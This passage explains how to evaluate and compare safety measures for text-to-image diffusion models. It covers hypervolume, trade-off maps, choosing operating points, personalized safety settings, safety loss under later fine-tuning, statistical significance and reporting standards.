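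Suppose method A has two settings, with unsafe rate and damage of (0.1, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2), and method B has one, at (0.3, 0.3). With the reference point at (1, 1), each setting dominates a rectangle:

- A's first setting covers 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and its second covers 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The rectangles overlap by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so A's hypervolume is 0.56.
- B covers 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

A wins. If the reference point moves to (0.7, 0.7), A's rectangles shrink to 0.06 and 0.10 with an overlap of 0.02, for a total of 0.14. B has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so B now wins, although the images are the same. The distant reference point favored A's extreme settings, and the nearer one favors B's compromise.

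A developer can avoid an arbitrary choice by placing the reference point at the worst values acceptable for the product, so that settings beyond it contribute nothing. Any paper should state its reference point and report whether another reasonable one changes the ranking.

An advantage of hypervolume over a weighted sum is that multiplying a loss by a constant, such as when switching from fractions to percentages, doesn't change the ranking of methods, because every area changes by the same factor. But testing more settings can raise a method's hypervolume and never lower it, so a fair comparison tests a similar number of settings for each method.

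Hypervolume also leaves out anything its input measures don't capture. With the unsafe rates and FIDs above, and a reference point of 50% unsafe and an FID of 60, the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion alone has a hypervolume of about 683. That is nearly twice the 357 for the three safe weights of Vice and colleagues together, but the comparison doesn't include diversity, where the preset did worst.

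### Trade-off maps

A hypervolume is a single number, so it doesn't show which aims conflict. *Trade-offs in Image Generation* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRIG-Bench to map conflicts between pairs of aims. The benchmark scores pictures on ten dimensions, including realism, style, relations between objects, and toxicity. Each prompt targets two dimensions. For example, a prompt for a comic-style castle to the left of a river tests style and position. The text-to-image part has 13,200 prompts, and two further parts cover image editing and pictures of a given subject.

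A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, rates each picture on each dimension. The program assigns values of 1, 0.5 and 0 to ratings such as "good", "medium" and "bad", averages these values weighted by the model's probability for each rating, and multiplies the result by the highest probability. This multiplication can give a picture with better ratings a lower score. For example, a picture with 60% on "good" and 40% on "medium" scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, while one with 100% on "medium" scores 0.5.

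Zhang and colleagues then sort each pair of dimensions into one of four types:

| Type | Pattern in the scores |
|---|---|
| Synergy | At least 80% of pictures score high on both |
| Bottleneck | At least half score low on both |
| Tilt | A high score on one often comes with a low score on the other |
| Dispersion | The two scores show no strong positive relationship |

Across the text-to-image models, realism formed a synergy with faithfulness to the requested content and a tilt with style. Realism and toxicity formed a bottleneck, meaning that many pictures for those prompts did badly on both. When both scores are low, both may have room to improve, so this result isn't evidence that safer pictures must look less realistic.

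The researchers also used the maps to adjust models, by fine-tuning on balanced examples or having GPT-4 rewrite prompts. An adjusted version of the model Sana scored higher than the original on all ten dimensions. The bias score improved most, from 0.48 to 0.66, while the toxicity score rose only from 0.35 to 0.37. The researchers used the same scoring system to guide the adjustment and measure its success, so an independent judge might find smaller gains.

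The maps don't show how raising the safety weight would affect realism, because Zhang and colleagues ran every model at its default settings. Each map describes only how scores vary from picture to picture. Their "diversity" class covers specialist knowledge and ambiguous prompts rather than variety between seeds. A developer could still adapt the method by drawing one map for each safety weight and seeing which pairs deteriorate.

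### Choosing an operating point

The operating point is the setting chosen for use. Some failures are unacceptable however good the images are, so a developer starts by setting limits. The developer does this before looking at the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose limits that a favourite setting happens to meet. The developer then discards every setting that breaks a limit and, from those that remain, chooses the one that does best on whatever matters most.

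Developers of different products may choose different settings from the same table. Suppose a children's service allows at most 15% of its pictures for I2P prompts to be unsafe. Of the six settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, only 0.95 meets this limit, so the service has to accept that setting's high FID. An artist's tool might allow a change in compactness of no more than 300 and an FID no worse than the unprotected model's. That leaves the unprotected model and the 0.75 and 0.85 settings. The 0.85 setting has the lowest unsafe rate of the three, at 31.9%, so the tool's developers would choose it.

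Neither answer is good enough for a real product. I2P prompts are far more likely than ordinary ones to produce harmful images, but a children's service would probably still find 12.8% too high. When no setting meets a limit the provider needs, the provider should add another measure, such as an output filter, or hold back the product, because loosening the limit would defeat its purpose. The artist's tool also needs a fixed ban on illegal material, whatever its other limits.

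Limits on refusals can matter as much as limits on harm. In the OVERT results described earlier, requiring at least 80% safe responses to harmful prompts leads to choosing the DALL-E 3 website. Setting a limit of 20% refusals on harmless prompts, then picking the safest system that meets it, leads to choosing the API version.

A limit should also apply to each category of harm separately, because one category can get worse even when the average is low. It should apply to the upper end of a confidence interval rather than the measured rate, so that a setting doesn't pass by luck.

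When a developer tests many settings and keeps the one with the best results, those results tend to overstate how well it performs, because it was chosen partly for a lucky sample. Testing the chosen setting again on prompts that played no part in the choice gives a fairer estimate.

### Different settings for different users

A provider whose users include both children and artists can use different settings for different users. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai et al., 2025) trained one model to adjust its output to a description of the user.

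The researchers simulated 1,000 users with different ages, genders, religions and states of health, and used GPT-4.1-mini to infer which kinds of content each would ban or allow. For each harmful concept, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe rewrite, and the researchers generated a picture from each. For unsafe prompts, they labelled the safe picture as better for users who banned the concept and the unsafe picture as better for users who allowed it. The dataset has 44,100 entries. They trained the model with DPO, the preference method described earlier, and added a module that feeds the user's profile into the cross-attention layers. The module adds about 6% to generation time.

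The researchers tested five profiles, from L1 (most permissive) to L5 (strictest). In the table, HPS is a score from a model trained on human preferences. Higher HPS, aesthetic and CLIP scores are better.

| Image model | Setting | Unsafe on I2P (%) | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 38.0 | 0.249 | 4.30 | 33.4 |
| | Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 18.2 | 0.254 | 4.24 | 32.1 |
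| | L1 | 17.5 | 0.258 | 4.36 | 32.0 |
| | L5 | 11.9 | 0.257 | 4.31 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | None | 31.2 | 0.284 | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| | SafetyDPO | 29.6 | 0.261 | 5.37 | 36.1 |
| | L1 | 18.3 | 0.302 | 6.05 | 36.4 |
| | L3 | 12.1 | 0.301 | 5.81 | 35.9 |
| | L5 | 5.1 | 0.287 | 5.51 | 34.3 |

On SDXL, the profiles work much like a safety weight. Going from L1 to L5 cuts the unsafe rate by almost three quarters and lowers all three quality and faithfulness scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the profiles span a narrow range. Even L1, the permissive profile, is about as strict as the strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion, so most of the safety gain comes from training that every user shares, and no profile gives an artist the original model's freedom.

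On SDXL, L1 beats the unprotected model on all four measures. Lei and colleagues attribute the better quality to relaxing over-cautious constraints, but better-looking training pictures are a more plausible reason, because the unprotected model had no such constraints. They also conclude that safety needn't reduce diversity, but their main results come from scoring pictures one at a time, which doesn't measure how much the pictures vary.

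GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model's pictures respected each user's limits. On SDXL, 68% did, compared with 57% for the best alternative, SafetyDPO with a language model rewriting the prompt for each user. For users absent from training, the figures were 65% and 54%. GPT-4.1-mini had also inferred the users' preferences, which may have favoured the method, though the researchers report that its judgements agreed well with those of human experts.

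A further test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the two kinds of information in a profile separately and together. The share of pictures that passed was 38% with personal details alone, 51% with only the lists of banned and allowed categories, and 64% with both. But the CLIP score was lower with both (32.2) than with the lists alone (33.6). Letting users choose categories from a menu would therefore give them much of the benefit without the system having to infer their wishes from their religion or health.

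Lei and colleagues also recommend explicit choices, because inferring people's preferences can stereotype them. They propose a minimum level of safety that no profile can lower, covering material such as child sexual abuse. This amounts to the procedure above, which sets limits for everyone before applying personal preferences.

### Whether safety survives later fine-tuning

An operating point can also stop being safe after the model is released. Companies and users often fine-tune a model on their own pictures to teach it a style or a subject. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that this can bring back suppressed content even when the new pictures are harmless. They applied the erasure method ESD to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on pictures of Pokémon.

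Some of their tests used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. When the researchers used LoRA for both the safety measure and the fine-tuning, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When they trained all the weights in both stages, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%, so the LoRA version looked safer at release but was less safe after fine-tuning. Unsafe content came back early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the cartoon style, which suggests that fine-tuning first undoes the safety training.

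Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, turned this risk into a benchmark. They fine-tuned protected models on harmless data and then repeated the safety tests. The name stands for the four scores: safety (S), prompt adherence (P), quality (Q) and robustness to harmless fine-tuning (R). Prompt adherence is a CLIP score relative to unprotected Stable Diffusion 3, and quality is a rescaled FID. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

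SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

A single low score lowers the harmonic mean sharply. AdvUnlearn's four scores, for example, are 0.894, 0.953, 0.780 and 0.159. Their ordinary average is 0.70, but their harmonic mean is 0.41.

The researchers tested 11 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows results for seven of them after fine-tuning all the denoising network's weights on three kinds of data: general COCO pictures, pictures with captions in four other languages, and artistic or medical pictures.

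| Method | Safety before fine-tuning | Robustness, general | Robustness, other languages | Robustness, art and medicine | SPQR, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 0.866 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
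| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.411 |
| FMN | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 | 0.392 |

Neither safety at release nor resistance to attack prompts reliably predicts safety afterwards. STEREO started with a higher safety score than RECE but was far less robust on general data. RECE failed much more often than AdvUnlearn in the attacks by Yousaf and colleagues, but here AdvUnlearn is the more fragile of the two.

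A developer who ran only the usual checks, FID and CLIP score, could easily miss the damage, because after general fine-tuning FID improved for all 11 methods and no CLIP score fell. Switching to LoRA does not reliably protect against the damage. It gave higher robustness than full fine-tuning for six methods but lower robustness for four, including UCE and AdvUnlearn.

The pattern also held in a smaller test on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where UCE scored 0.850 for robustness on general data and ESD scored 0.559.

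The robustness scores are useful for ranking methods but hard to interpret on their own. The printed formula is 1/(1 + exp(change in harmfulness)), which gives 0.5 when fine-tuning changes nothing. One method's score of 1.000 would require a large improvement in safety, so the scores probably come from a different formula. Readers therefore can't tell from them how many more unsafe pictures a user would see.

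A method's quality score depends on which other methods it is compared with, because the worst and best FIDs in the comparison set the scale. EraseDiff, with the worst FID, received 0.050 for quality and an SPQR of 0.166. The paper suggests 0.001 as the lowest possible quality score, and with that value EraseDiff's SPQR would fall to 0.004. Other choices matter less. Alam and colleagues tried nine variations in weights and scaling, and the same three methods remained the top three. They sensibly advise readers to look at the four scores alongside the total, but diversity and over-refusal would still need separate tests.

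Kim and colleagues propose a way to preserve the chosen safety setting when a model is fine-tuned. They train the safety measure as a separate LoRA module, detach it while the model learns from new images, and reattach it afterwards. They report that this prevents the model from relearning harmful content without hurting its performance on the new task. The method works only if whoever fine-tunes the model is willing to reattach the module.

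### When a difference is too small to matter

On I2P, the 0.95 setting narrowly beat the strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion (12.8% unsafe against 13.5%). Classifier errors could reverse this lead, as shown earlier, and so could chance.

Assume one independent picture for each of the 4,703 prompts. The standard error of a rate p measured on n pictures is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 0.49 percentage points for 12.8% and 0.50 for 13.5%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.49² + 0.50²) = 0.70 points, which is as large as the difference itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +2.1 points. If the two settings were equally safe, a gap of at least 0.7 points would appear in about three out of ten repetitions.

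Three independent pictures per prompt would narrow the interval to between −0.1 and +1.5, which still includes zero. Pictures for the same prompt resemble one another, so the interval would actually narrow less than this. A researcher would need about 36,500 independent pictures for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.7 points.

Testing both methods on the same prompts and seeds makes it possible to detect a difference with fewer images. Only the prompts on which the methods disagree are then evidence of which is safer. A gap of 0.7 points is a net difference of about 33 prompts. If the methods disagreed on 200 prompts in all, that would be 2.3 standard errors and probably a real difference, but if they disagreed on 600, it would be 1.3 standard errors. This calculation requires the result for each image, which is another reason not to copy averages from earlier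 papers.

The near tie also conceals large differences between categories.

| Category | Safe weight 0.95, unsafe (%) | Safe Latent Diffusion, strong, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Violence | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Sexual | 18.0 | 7.8 |
| Shocking | 2.7 | 21.5 |
| Illegal activity | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| Published average | 12.8 | 13.5 |
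| Plain average of the seven | 11.8 | 14.3 |

A service trying to avoid shocking pictures would clearly choose the 0.95 setting, while one trying to avoid sexual content would lean towards Safe Latent Diffusion, subject to the doubts about definitions above. The type of average also matters, since weighting the seven categories equally increases the gap from 0.7 to 2.4 points.

### What to report

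A reader should be able to repeat the test, or pick a different operating point from the same results. That requires:

- The image model and its exact version and date, with the text encoder, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale.
- Every setting of the safety measure, including thresholds, warm-up steps, fixed phrases and lists of unsafe terms. A preset's name is not enough if later software could change its values.
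- The full sweep, including the safety measure switched off and the settings that did badly. A single favourable row gives readers no way to apply their own limits.
- Results on three kinds of prompt: harmful ones, harmless ones that look risky, and ordinary harmless ones. Refusals need their own column, and each unsafe rate needs its denominator.
- Unsafe rates for each category of harm, with the rule for averaging them.
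- Separate measures of fidelity, prompt faithfulness and diversity, with diversity measured across several seeds for the same prompt. A combined index can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them.
- The classifier, its version, the labels that count as unsafe, and its error rates on a hand-labelled sample of the pictures under test.
- The seeds, the number of pictures per prompt, and a confidence interval for every rate. If training is involved, results from more than one training run.
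- The results after a standard round of harmless fine-tuning, if others will be able to fine-tune the model.

Alam and colleagues checked their automatic classifiers against the majority verdict of three people who labelled 250 pictures. The classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of the safe pictures and missed 11% of the unsafe ones; the miss rate was 17% in the violence category. But they flagged only 0.4% of MACE's pictures in the main test, so their false-positive rate there must have been far below 10%. Error rates change with the pictures, so a hand-labelled sample should include some from each method and from both ends of the sweep.
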